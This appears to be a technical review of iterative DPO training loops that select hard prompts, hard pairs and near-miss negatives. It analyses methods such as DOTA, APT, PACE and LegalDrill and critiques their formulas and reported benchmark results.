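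It's also unclear whether the last selection step samples problems at random or takes those with the highest weights. The paper divides each cluster's share by its size to get a weight for every problem. The weight is proportional to errors + 1, which is 3 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C in the example. The paper describes the shares as sampling probabilities, but then sorts all the problems by weight and takes the top ones. To fill 400 places, random sampling would take about 94 problems from A, 169 from B and 137 from C, while sorting would take none from A, 200 from B and all 200 from C. Anyone reproducing the method would have to check the code.

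### Hard prompts without an answer key

For open-ended requests, a low score from a judge can stand in for a low pass rate. This is reasonable if the judge marks every answer against the same written criteria. Using a reward model's scores is riskier, because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. An average reward of 2 on one prompt and 5 on another therefore needn't mean that the model did worse on the first.

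Selecting prompts by the spread of their answers' scores avoids this problem. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how much a reward model's predicted preferences vary across the answers to one prompt. The variance is zero if all the answers get the same reward, much as when every sample passes or every sample fails on a mathematics problem. The paper shows that prompts with low variance can produce only small gradient updates. In its experiments, training on high-variance prompts gave better results on chat benchmarks than training on randomly selected ones.

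Another option needs no judge at all. The entropy of the model's answers is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers, and M samples give an estimate:

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π(y_m|x)

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in online DPO on models with up to seven billion parameters. They selected the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin in either direction, and then asked a judge to label those pairs. Win rates were no better overall than with random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

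Judging by its formula, entropy may be a poor guide to mistakes because it measures variety, and many different answers to an open-ended request can all be good. It also adds up log-probabilities over every token, so prompts that call for an essay will tend to score higher than those that call for a sentence. Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation, that answers sampled from the current model are already so informative that careful selection adds little. They tested only this selection rule, and only on chat and safety data, so their result isn't evidence against using pass rates in mathematics.

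### Hard pairs: when does the model learn the right order?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's difficulty by how long DPO takes to learn it. Let m_t be the pair's implicit reward margin after t training steps, on a run that does not train on the pair. Then

learned step = the smallest t₀ such that m_t > δ for every t > t₀

They set δ to 0.4, a margin at which the implicit rewards give the chosen answer a 60% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.01, the chosen answer's log-ratio must exceed the rejected answer's by 40 to reach that margin.

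Computing the learned step means testing the model after every update, so they also use a cheaper measure:

validation loss = −log σ( m̂ )

Here m̂ is the pair's margin under a model trained with DPO on other pairs from the same dataset. A loss above 0.69 means this model ranks the pair wrongly. To score a whole dataset, Gao and colleagues split it randomly in half, train one model on each half and use each model to score the half it has not seen. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. The rankings from the two measures correlated at about 0.93. The order in which a model learned the pairs was also much the same across ten runs with different seeds and training subsets, which is good evidence that the measures are measuring something stable.

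The six scoring models need as much training as three passes over the full dataset. That may be acceptable for a fixed dataset, but a loop produces new pairs every round and would have to repeat this training each time. Gao and colleagues use the measure in one-shot DPO to remove the hardest pairs rather than to concentrate on them.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, make the opposite choice and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins. They compute these margins with a model that has already been through DPO, which is typically not the model they go on to train. Negative margins count as the smallest, so pairs that the scoring model misranks are selected first.

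They justify this by saying that pairs with smaller margins have larger gradients. In the scoring model, these pairs do get a larger weight, σ(−margin). But a new model starts with equal weights on all pairs, whatever their margins in the scoring model, so the gradient argument doesn't establish that these pairs will move it more. The case for the method has to rest on its results.

Some researchers do the opposite and keep the pairs with the widest margins. *Less is More* (2025) measures the margin by combining the scores of reward models with DPO's implicit reward. In iterative DPO, it reports an improvement of roughly 3% from training on a quarter of the new pairs. Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep because a narrow or negative margin can mean either that the model has something left to learn or that the label is wrong, and the margin alone doesn't show which. Favouring hard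 pairs is safer in mathematics than in chat because a verifier can supply the labels, which reduces the risk of error.

### Preference perplexity and DOTA

Resetting the reference model each round makes the implicit reward margin useless for ranking new pairs, because every margin returns to zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, avoid this by leaving the reference model out. For their method, DOTA, they define the preference perplexity (PFP) of a pair as

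PFP = log π(y_r|x) − log π(y_c|x)

A positive value means the current model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. The model computes both log-probabilities while generating the answers, so PFP adds almost no computation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues present PFP as an approximation to the size of the DPO gradient. With frequent resets, the weight in the gradient stays close to one half, which leaves roughly

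(β/2) · ∇( log π(y_r|x) − log π(y_c|x) )

They conclude from this that a larger PFP guarantees a larger gradient. That doesn't follow, because a quantity can be large while its gradient is small. In the simplest counterexample, each answer is one token long, and PFP equals the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Its gradient with respect to the logits has the same size whether the rejected answer is a thousand times as probable as the chosen one or a thousandth as probable. PFP is better understood as a direct measure of how strongly the model favours the answer the judge rejected.

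PFP also depends on the length of the answers. If the tokens in both answers have an average log-probability of −0.5, a chosen answer of 300 tokens totals −150 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens totals −100. PFP is then 50, even though the two answers are equally likely per token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately omit length normalisation because they want to assess the whole answer. This probably favours pairs in which the longer answer won, which could train the model to write longer answers.

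DOTA uses PFP, a measure of hard pairs, to choose prompts before generating most of the answers. It starts with a random 3% of the questions, generates pairs for them, and fine-tunes an embedding model so that questions leading to similar pairs lie close together. It then groups all the questions into clusters, about 125 of them for one dataset. In each of three rounds, it repeatedly picks the cluster with the highest score, generates pairs for a few of its questions and updates the score:

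score of cluster j = average PFP of cluster j + α · √( 2 ln T / (T_j + 1) )

T_j is the number of times DOTA has picked cluster j, and T is the total over all clusters. The second term is larger for clusters DOTA has rarely picked, and α shrinks as T grows, so DOTA shifts from exploring clusters towards exploiting those with high PFP. This is a standard approach to multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. DOTA stops once it has used 30% of the questions.

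| | Random 30% | All questions | DOTA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, average accuracy (%) | 39.3 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, average accuracy (%) | 49.4 | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, average accuracy (%) | 42.9 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Compute for Llama 3 8B (10¹⁸ operations) | 5.8 | 19.8 | 6.0 |

Across nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, DOTA roughly matched training on every question while using less than a third of the compute. It clearly beat random selection, but Oh and colleagues' entropy-based method did not. One likely reason is that PFP, unlike entropy, compares the model's probabilities with a judge's verdict.

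Relying on the judge is also risky, because PFP is high wherever the model and the judge disagree strongly, including where the judge is wrong. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues switched to a weaker reward model, DOTA still outperformed the other selection methods on open-ended tasks. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 59.7%, against 56.3% for random selection. The contribution of the fine-tuned embeddings is less clear, because the reported accuracies for clustering without them match those for random selection to two decimal places on all three models, which looks like a reporting error.

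### Hard negatives

A pass-or-fail check can't distinguish near misses from other wrong answers, so finding them requires a finer measure. *HPS* (2025) uses rewards, defining hard negatives as the dispreferred answers closest in reward to the preferred one. Its loss penalises these more heavily than obviously bad answers.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, examine the reasoning itself. They use one-shot DPO on mathematics, with a program that compares each solution with a reference solution and gives it six error scores. These cover the final answer, logical consistency, algebra and arithmetic, relevance, missing or redundant steps, and the order of steps. A weighted sum of all six is the solution's wrongness. A second sum, absurdity, leaves out the final answer and the arithmetic:

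absurdity = 0.35 · logic + 0.30 · structure + 0.20 · order + 0.15 · relevance

If each score runs from 0 to 1, a solution whose only fault is its final answer has a wrongness of 0.25 and an absurdity of 0. A solution that reaches the right answer through contradictory and missing steps can have a wrongness of 0.35 and an absurdity of 0.65. They define a hard negative as a solution that the model gives with high confidence, that is close to correct, and that has high absurdity or a specific logical flaw.

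The training weights partly work against this definition, which favours confident mistakes, because they give more weight to mistakes the model is less confident in. Each solution's weight is the sum of its wrongness, one minus the model's confidence in the final answer, and its perplexity (a measure of how improbable its tokens are) divided by 100. Perplexity typically ranged from 5 to 150, so the perplexity term can vary by about 1.5, more than either of the others.

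### Two uses of uncertainty

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, look for the places within an answer where the model is likely to go wrong. Their measure for the token at position t is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens:

Δ_t = p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token) + ε

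The constant ε only keeps the value above zero. A high Δ_t means the model is confident, although the paper calls it uncertainty. Δ_t is 0.85 if the top two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 5%, and 0.05 if they have 40% and 35%. Correct answers had a higher average Δ_t than incorrect ones on all the tasks the researchers examined.

They use Δ_t inside the loss rather than to select examples. Each token's probability is multiplied by its Δ_t, and when Δ_t falls below 0.3, the next five tokens also get low values. This is meant to control training token by token, but it may not, because the logarithm turns the multiplier into an added term. Unless training also differentiates through Δ_t, that term shifts the pair's margin, which changes the weight of the whole pair but not how the gradient is divided among its tokens.

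Selection depends instead on what the model has learned. For each question, Li and colleagues sample ten answers from the current model and ten from the original model before fine-tuning, and sort the results into three states:

- Unlearned: the current model gets the question wrong, and the chosen answer comes from the dataset.
- Mis-learned: the original model gets it right but the current model gets it wrong.
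- Well-learned: the current model gives both right and wrong answers.

The "well-learned" examples fall in what SAI-DPO would call the solvable band, and the label overstates how well the model has learned them. The "mis-learned" state separates what the model never knew from what fine-tuning made it forget, which a pass rate cannot do.

With Llama 3 8B, the average score over six tests of database queries, programming and mathematics rose from 54.5% after SFT to 56.1% after one round and 57.4% after three. Ordinary DPO averaged 53.9%. Leaving out the unlearned pairs lowered scores by about one point on the database tests and only 0.1 points on programming and mathematics, so questions the model gets wrong seem to account for a small part of the gain.

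Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, treat uncertainty as a reason to distrust a pair. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an estimator several times with random parts of the network switched off. If its output for a pair varies between runs, they treat the label as uncertain, and the loop favours pairs with more reliable labels. A hard-sample method might seek out some of the uncertain pairs.

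### Measuring again each round, on the model itself

Training changes which examples are hard. If a prompt's pass rate rises from 50% to 95% during a round, its chance of giving a usable pair from eight samples falls from 99% to 34%. If another prompt's pass rate rises from 1% to 20%, its chance rises from 8% to 83%. A list of hard prompts from the first round would therefore waste samples on problems the model has since learned and leave out problems it has only recently started to solve. Rao and colleagues saw the number of hard problems fall and the number of easy ones rise over successive rounds. This is compatible with the stable learning order that Gao and colleagues found, because the model can solve more examples without their difficulty ranking changing.

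Repeated measurement with a probe takes little time. Rao and colleagues generated answers for 2,000 problems in about ten minutes, whereas a full round took more than five hours.

They also tested whether difficulty scores from another model would work. The 14-billion-parameter model that labelled the topics scored the problems' difficulty, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on problems selected by those scores. It averaged 49.9% over eight mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for random sampling and 53.7% for SAI-DPO with difficulty measured on the Qwen model itself. Rao and colleagues conclude that a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

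That is plausible, but the two versions differed in more than the source of their difficulty scores. The version with external scores also went through the problems from easy to hard. Its results on five of the eight tests are identical to those of a separate "curriculum" experiment in the same paper, so the two may well be the same run. The version with internal scores also targeted weak topics, and without that targeting it scored 51.4%, below random sampling. About three-quarters of the gap between the two versions' results comes from two tests, Minerva and AMC23, while the external version did better on MATH and AIME 2024. The experiment is stronger evidence for the full SAI-DPO method than for self-measured difficulty alone.

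Qi and colleagues' results also suggest that external scores can be useful. In more than two-thirds of their comparisons, training on 10% of the pairs, selected using other models' scores, gave better results than training on the full dataset. But they trained only once on a fixed set of pairs, so they didn't test whether such scores remain useful as the model changes.

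## How are those mistakes turned into training pairs?

DPO needs a better answer to the same prompt to pair with each wrong one. To get one, a training loop can keep sampling until the model answers correctly, use the reference answer from the dataset, or have the model correct its error. Researchers also choose or write rejected answers that are nearly right.

*APT* (Rao, Lin et al., 2025) gives an example from GSM8K. Martha has 68 apples, Tim has 30 fewer than Martha, and Harry has half as many as Tim, so Harry has 19. A fine-tuned model mistook Martha's 68 apples for Tim's and answered 34. The table pairs a shortened version of this error with three possible chosen answers. One is the dataset's reference solution, and the other two are illustrative.

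| Source of the chosen answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample from the model | Half of Martha's 68 is 34. Half of the 30 that Tim lacks is 15. Harry has 34 − 15 = 19. | Let x be Tim's apples. Martha has 68, so x = 68. Harry has 68 ÷ 2 = 34. |
| The reference solution | 68 − 30 = 38. 38 ÷ 2 = 19. | The same |
| The model's correction of its error | Let x be Tim's apples. Martha has 68, so x = 68 − 30 = 38. Harry has 38 ÷ 2 = 19. | The same |

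All three chosen answers are right, but they would teach the model slightly different things. The new sample takes another route and the reference solution is terser, so DPO could reinforce the route or the terseness along with the correct arithmetic. The correction departs from the wrong answer only at the mistake.

### Sampling until an answer is right

The basic loop takes its chosen answers from the model's own correct attempts, so they are answers the model can already produce. The drawback is that getting one correct answer takes an average of 20 attempts at a pass rate of 5%, and 100 at 1%.

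A check on the final answer would also accept a solution that gave Tim 98 apples and then stated, without explanation, that Harry has 19. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining or Synthesis?* that right answers with faulty reasoning like this are more common among those that took many attempts to find, and their human graders found the same pattern.

They also argue that these answers pull the model further from its reference model. Suppose that the reference model solves a problem with probability α and training raises this to η. The KL divergence on that problem must then be at least

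η · log( η/α ) + (1 − η) · log( (1 − η)/(1 − α) )

Raising the model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.37, while raising it from one in sixteen to 90% requires at least 2.18. The bound is correct, but it depends only on how hard the problem is and how much the model improves, so it would be the same if the chosen answer were a reference solution or a correction. It is therefore a reason for caution with very hard problems, but not a reason to prefer one source of chosen answers over another.

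### Using the reference answer

If the dataset includes a reference answer, it can be paired with a single wrong sample, even if the model never solves the problem. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method from 2024, pairs every reference answer with the model's own answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Just Say What You Want* that this assumes the reference is always better, which may not be true. The chosen answers are also off-policy, since a person or another model wrote them.

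APT, short for "weakness case acquisition and iterative preference training", adds a judge so that the loop can concentrate on answers that are actually bad:

1. The current model answers every question in its training set.
2. Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter model built for grading, compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 1 to 5 for correctness, usefulness, coherence and completeness. Answers that score below 4 are "bad cases".
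3. A tagging model labels the questions by topic, such as "arithmetic" or "word problem". For each tag, APT averages the embeddings of the bad cases and retrieves the closest questions from a pool of public instruction data. It retrieves as many as there are bad cases.
4. The model answers the retrieved questions too. In both sets, the reference answer becomes the chosen one and the model's answer the rejected one.
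5. The model trains on all the pairs with the DPO loss plus a supervised term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.5. The cycle then repeats.

Rao, Lin and colleagues expected bad cases to be rare, so they used retrieval to try to prevent overfitting. In the mathematics run, however, about 42,000 of 59,000 answers scored below 4. Only about 7,000 of the 59,000 questions came from GSM8K, and the rest came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so at least 35,000 of the bad cases came from Alpaca.

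In the algorithm as published, the judge scores only the model's answers to the original questions. APT then retrieves another 42,000 questions and uses the model's answer to each as the rejected response, without checking that it is worse than the reference. For half of the pairs, APT therefore assumes, as SPIN does, that the reference is better.

### What APT gained

Rao, Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics, programming and general instructions, then ran APT on them separately for each of the three domains.

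| Model and test | Before | More SFT on bad and similar cases | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 34.1 | 32.6 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 25.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 19.1 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 58.2 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 43.7 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 27.2 | 35.0 |

Further SFT is a useful comparison because it uses the same kind of data without the rejected answers. APT did better in all six rows, though by only 0.3 points for Llama on HumanEval. Average scores on seven tests of general ability stayed level or rose slightly, so the extra training caused no obvious forgetting.

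Llama scored 25.0% on AlpacaEval with APT, well below the 34.3% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and Alpaca alone. The mixed training had apparently damaged its ability to follow instructions, and APT recovered less than half of the loss.

APT's ablations on Llama-2-7B give some idea of where the gains come from. The first four rows below appear to be results after one round.

| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
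|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases only | 36.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Bad cases and an equal number of similar ones | 38.1 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
| Bad cases and three times as many similar ones | 37.7 | 27.4 | 21.2 |
| Equal numbers, without the supervised term | 36.5 | 27.4 | 22.7 |
| Every model answer rejected, no retrieval, repeated rounds | 35.9 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Full APT, with the model as its own judge | 34.8 | 26.0 | 18.7 |
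| Full APT | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |

The separate judge matters most, since almost all of the improvement disappeared when the model graded itself. Retrieval helps in mathematics and programming, but the topic tags make no difference on GSM8K, where retrieval without them also reached 38.1%. On AlpacaEval, retrieval without tags lowered the score to 21.4%, so the tags may prevent irrelevant questions from hurting performance.

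Rao, Lin and colleagues use "iterative DPO" for the version that rejects every model answer. APT beat it by 1.5 to 3.3 points. That baseline takes its chosen answers from the dataset, whereas an ordinary iterative DPO loop samples them. APT wasn't compared with such a loop, so its results suggest that judging and retrieval improve pairs built from reference answers, but not that those pairs are better than sampled ones. Training on bad cases alone did about as well as rejecting every answer, so much of APT's lead may come from the retrieved questions.

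### Having the model correct its own error

Rao, Yu and colleagues propose PACE (proximal alignment via corrective exploration), which samples very little and turns failures into pairs:

1. Sample two solutions to each problem.
2. If one is right and the other wrong, use them as an ordinary pair. If both are right, skip the problem.
3. If both are wrong, give the model the problem, one of its wrong solutions and the correct final answer, and ask for a solution that leads to that answer.
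4. Remove the final answer from the correction and have the model finish from the remaining reasoning. Discard the correction if the result is wrong.
5. Pair the correction with whichever wrong solution the model finds more probable.

Suppose both samples in the apple problem give 34. The model then receives one of them along with the number 19 and writes a new solution. PACE removes the final answer from that solution, and the model has to reach 19 again from the steps.

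Step 4 guards against solutions that merely state the given answer, but it is a fairly weak check because the steps may still contain that answer. If the last step is "38 ÷ 2 = 19", the model only has to copy the 19. The check can also miss mistakes that don't affect the final answer. In one correction in the paper, the model derives a = 2b and b = −1 but then uses a = 2 instead of −2. The answer is still correct because the problem asks for an absolute value that is the same either way.

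PACE generates at most three full solutions per problem, so a loop that samples 16 generates at least 5.3 times as many, ignoring PACE's short check. Rao, Yu and colleagues ran four rounds of 40,000 problems each and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests. The comparison loops paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one from N samples.

| Average accuracy (%) | Before | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | PACE |
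|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

On Llama, PACE scored 1.5 points higher than 16-sample training in a fifth of the processing time. But two-sample training without corrections took the same time as PACE and scored only 0.5 points lower, and both results had a standard deviation of 0.5 across three runs. Most of PACE's advantage over 16-sample training therefore came from sampling less, and the benefit of the corrections is uncertain. On Qwen3-4B, 16-sample training scored slightly higher than PACE but took about five times as long.

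Rao, Yu and colleagues say more sampling hurt Llama because of lucky guesses and drift. Another possible cause is the amount of training, since 16 samples produced 16,241 pairs and two samples produced 5,246. When every version trained on 5,000 pairs, the scores for 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples were all between 21.3% and 21.4%, while PACE scored 21.9%. The measured KL divergence also rose roughly in step with the number of pairs, from 0.0031 to 0.0071. PACE had 6,197 pairs and a divergence of 0.0029, about what its number of pairs would predict.

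Llama's starting scores were also oddly low. It scored 29.0% on Math500 before training, compared with 47.4% in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and even with PACE it reached only 36.6%. Differences in prompts or answer checking may explain this. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

PACE did worse in one test on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, PACE reached 34.1% accuracy, while sampling rose steadily from 33.7% with 2 samples to 36.3% with 16. A very small model may be too weak to correct itself well. With extended reasoning on, PACE matched the best sampling result at 40.6%.

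Accuracy depends heavily on how the corrections are made. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 22.2% to 18.0% when the model was given the right answer but not its wrong solution, and to 21.0% without the check in step 4. Both are below the 21.7% reached with no corrections, so poor corrections were worse than none. Supervised training on the corrections alone gave 11.0%, below the untrained model, so the wrong solution evidently has to stay in the pair.

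### When the two answers are almost identical

Programs are well suited to correction because tests can show whether a repair has worked. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with programs and tests from GPT-4o. On the first attempt, 36.7% of the programs pass, and after up to five repairs, about 67.5% do. Each repaired program becomes a chosen answer, and an earlier failing version becomes the rejected one. After filtering, about 59,000 pairs remain for one-shot training.

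Such pairs isolate the mistake, but the ordinary DPO loss also penalises correct text after it. Tokens before the first difference are the same in both answers and have the same probabilities, so they cancel out. From that point on, DPO lowers the probability of everything in the rejected answer. In the apple problem, it would penalise "Harry has" after the mistake about Tim, although only the number is wrong.

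Wu and colleagues therefore compute the loss on every token of the chosen program but only on the changed lines of the rejected one. The opening that the two programs share no longer cancels out of the loss, so training also raises its probability, much as a supervised term would. Ordinary DPO left DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over nine programming scores at 45.5%, while the modified loss raised it to 48.8%. On CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, ordinary DPO lowered the average from 49.3% to 47.0%, while the modified loss raised it to 52.5%.

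### Finding rejected answers that are nearly right

Correction produces a close pair by changing the chosen answer. Another option is to search a large pool of wrong answers for near misses. Lu and colleagues applied their six-score mathematics verifier to about 600,000 solutions, most of which they threw away:

| Stage | Solutions or pairs left |
|---|---|
| Initial pool | 600,000 solutions |
| Remove empty, truncated or nonsensical solutions | 520,000 |
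| Remove correct solutions with almost no flaws | 380,000 |
| Remove solutions that are completely off track | 280,000 |
| Select hard negatives and form pairs | 10,000 pairs |

A hard negative needed a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one raised score for structure or logic. In one example, a customer buys four $3 notebooks at a 10% discount and pays with $20. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives $8.00 in change instead of $9.20. The verifier scores it 1.0 for the wrong final answer, 0.41 for logical inconsistency and low elsewhere, which gives a wrongness of 0.37. A wrong final answer alone isn't enough to reach 0.3, so the filter tends to select solutions with contradictions rather than isolated slips.

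Lu and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models. Their baseline was DPO on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the same pool.

| Model and test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
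| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

Hard negatives did better than random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points on every test, and the result was consistent over several runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers, because the verifier also selected chosen answers with sound reasoning and gave the pairs different weights, while the baseline checked only final answers and weighted all pairs equally.

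The solutions came from a seven-billion-parameter model, so the mistakes were not the small models' own. Lu and colleagues suggest sampling from the small model instead, which would make the method easier to use in a loop. The verifier is fairly fast, at about 0.6 seconds per solution, but most of its weights are hand-picked.

### Writing wrong answers to order

A stronger model can also write the near misses. LegalDrill, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, does this for legal questions, where a yes-or-no verdict can be right for bad reasons. It trains Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run locally on confidential documents. Each round has four stages:

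1. The small model answers a sample of legal questions and explains its reasoning.
2. A stronger model diagnoses each error and writes a general instruction for reproducing it. One such instruction is to treat a limited right as absolute by ignoring the condition that limits it.
3. For each training question, the stronger model picks several instructions and writes a wrong answer that follows each one. It then writes a correct answer with the wrong one in view.
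4. The small model judges both answers. A pair stays only if the small model is sufficiently more inclined to call the wrong answer correct than the right one.

Because the instructions don't mention particular contracts, one diagnosed error can produce pairs for many questions. The last stage selects hard pairs without comparing the probabilities of whole answers, so it avoids the length problem that affects DOTA's preference perplexity. For each answer, it uses

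s = P("correct") / ( P("correct") + P("incorrect") )

and keeps pairs for which s(rejected) − s(chosen) exceeds a threshold. The small model first goes through SFT on the chosen answers and then trains with DPO, resetting the reference model each round.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B before | After LegalDrill | Stronger model, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79 | 96 | 98 |
| Contract clauses | 87 | 93 | 96 |
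| Tax law | 66 | 73 | 86 |
| Privacy policies | 47 | 85 | 83 |

These gains are large, and most came within two rounds. The reasoning improved less on some tasks. In tax law, a separate judge model found no error in 42% of the trained model's answers, up from 37%, even though 73% of the verdicts were right.

Li and colleagues compared DPO only with SFT and found that DPO did better. They didn't compare their pairs with ordinary DPO pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the diagnosis and how much from learning from a much stronger model.

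The pair also depends heavily on the dataset's verdict, because the stronger model has to argue for that verdict in one answer and against it in the other. In the paper's example, the question is whether a privacy policy describes third parties collecting a phone's network address. The chosen answer is yes, partly because the policy doesn't prohibit it. The rejected answer reasonably objects that the policy says only that the app collects the address. Training on this pair could teach the model the expected verdict along with a poor argument for it. Using invented hallucinations as rejected answers in factuality work carries a similar risk.

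### Narrowing the gap over rounds

An earlier approach made the rejected answers gradually better as training progressed. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid a judge because small models judge poorly. When Mistral-7B graded its own answers, it gave about 80% of them 4 out of 5, so the grades barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. They instead asked the model for an answer worth 10 out of 10, which became the chosen one, and another worth 3 out of 10, which became the rejected one.

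In the second round, they asked for a rejected answer with a score of 5. The third-round score was 7 in the reported experiments but 9 in the description of the method. Their reasoning was that a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers is useful at first, but the model soon learns to recognise obviously worse answers and needs subtler contrasts.

| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
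|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer always worth 3 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Rejected answer worth 3, then 5, then 7 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 25.9 |

These results are for Mistral-7B, trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. With a fixed gap, the second and third rounds added almost nothing. Narrowing the gap added 2.5 points, but scores on MT-Bench, another chat test, were almost the same with either schedule (6.0 and 5.9 out of 10). This is modest evidence for moving from easy to hard pairs.

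The method also labels each pair by the scores it requested, without checking which answer is better. Requests for higher scores did produce better answers on average, as rated by a separate reward model. But on a particular prompt, an answer written to deserve a 7 may be better than one written to deserve a 10, and such reversals are likely to become more common as the requested scores get closer.

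## Do repeated rounds and hard-sample selection each improve on one-shot DPO?

A loop that targets mistakes differs from one-shot DPO mainly in that it repeats training and chooses its examples. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers need to compare one-shot DPO with a loop that picks its prompts at random, using the same prompts and judge for both. They then need to compare that random loop with one that selects hard examples to isolate the effect of targeting. Most experiments test only one of these effects, and they also tend to let something else vary, such as the amount of training, the source of the answers or the quality of the judge.

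### More passes over old pairs, or new pairs?

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores rise over several rounds simply because the model trains for longer. It used OpenChat 3.5, a chat model with seven billion parameters. One version trained for several epochs (full passes over the data) on the first round's pairs. Another trained for one epoch per round, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model labelled new answers before the second and third rounds. New rounds kept raising the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, while extra epochs on the first round's pairs brought no significant gain after the first epoch.

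| Win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 17.7 | 13.0 |
| DPO on the first round's pairs | 29.6 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds | 45.5 | 18.1 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.5 | 20.7 |

Longer training on the same pairs therefore doesn't explain the gain of 16 to 21 points on AlpacaEval 2. But one-shot DPO still scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. With the length penalty, accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because without it the average answer grew to about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

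The test also changed the source of the answers. In the first round, Liu and colleagues took the two highest-ranked answers to each prompt from Nectar, a public dataset, instead of sampling from the model. The extra epochs therefore reused off-policy pairs in which both answers were good, while the later rounds used the model's own answers. Some of the gain may come from that switch, and one-shot DPO could also train on the model's own answers.

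*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two single-round training runs of Mistral-7B-Instruct. One used 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models, and the other used 60,000 pairs of Mistral's own answers to the same prompts. PairRM, a small reward model, ranked the answers in both. The length-controlled win rate was 20.8% with the UltraFeedback answers and 23.7% with the model's own, and the Arena-Hard scores were 13.6% and 17.6%. Training on its own answers also made the model's responses about a third longer. A fair one-shot baseline should therefore use answers from the starting model, and many published baselines don't.

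### The same amount of data in more rounds

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of training rounds while keeping the total number of preference pairs the same. They trained on each pair for only one epoch, so the number of training steps also stayed roughly constant. Splitting the data into more, smaller rounds gave higher peak scores and steadier training on the chat benchmarks.

The benefit levelled off as the rounds became smaller, and Shen and colleagues settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates at their batch size of 256. This fits what Lanchantin and colleagues found earlier: refreshing the generating model every 100 updates worked about as well for mathematics as refreshing it after every update.

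Each new round in this experiment also reset the reference model and had the latest model write new prompts for itself. Shen and colleagues think the fresh answers and the updated reference model both help, but the experiment can't separate their effects. More rounds also produced longer answers.

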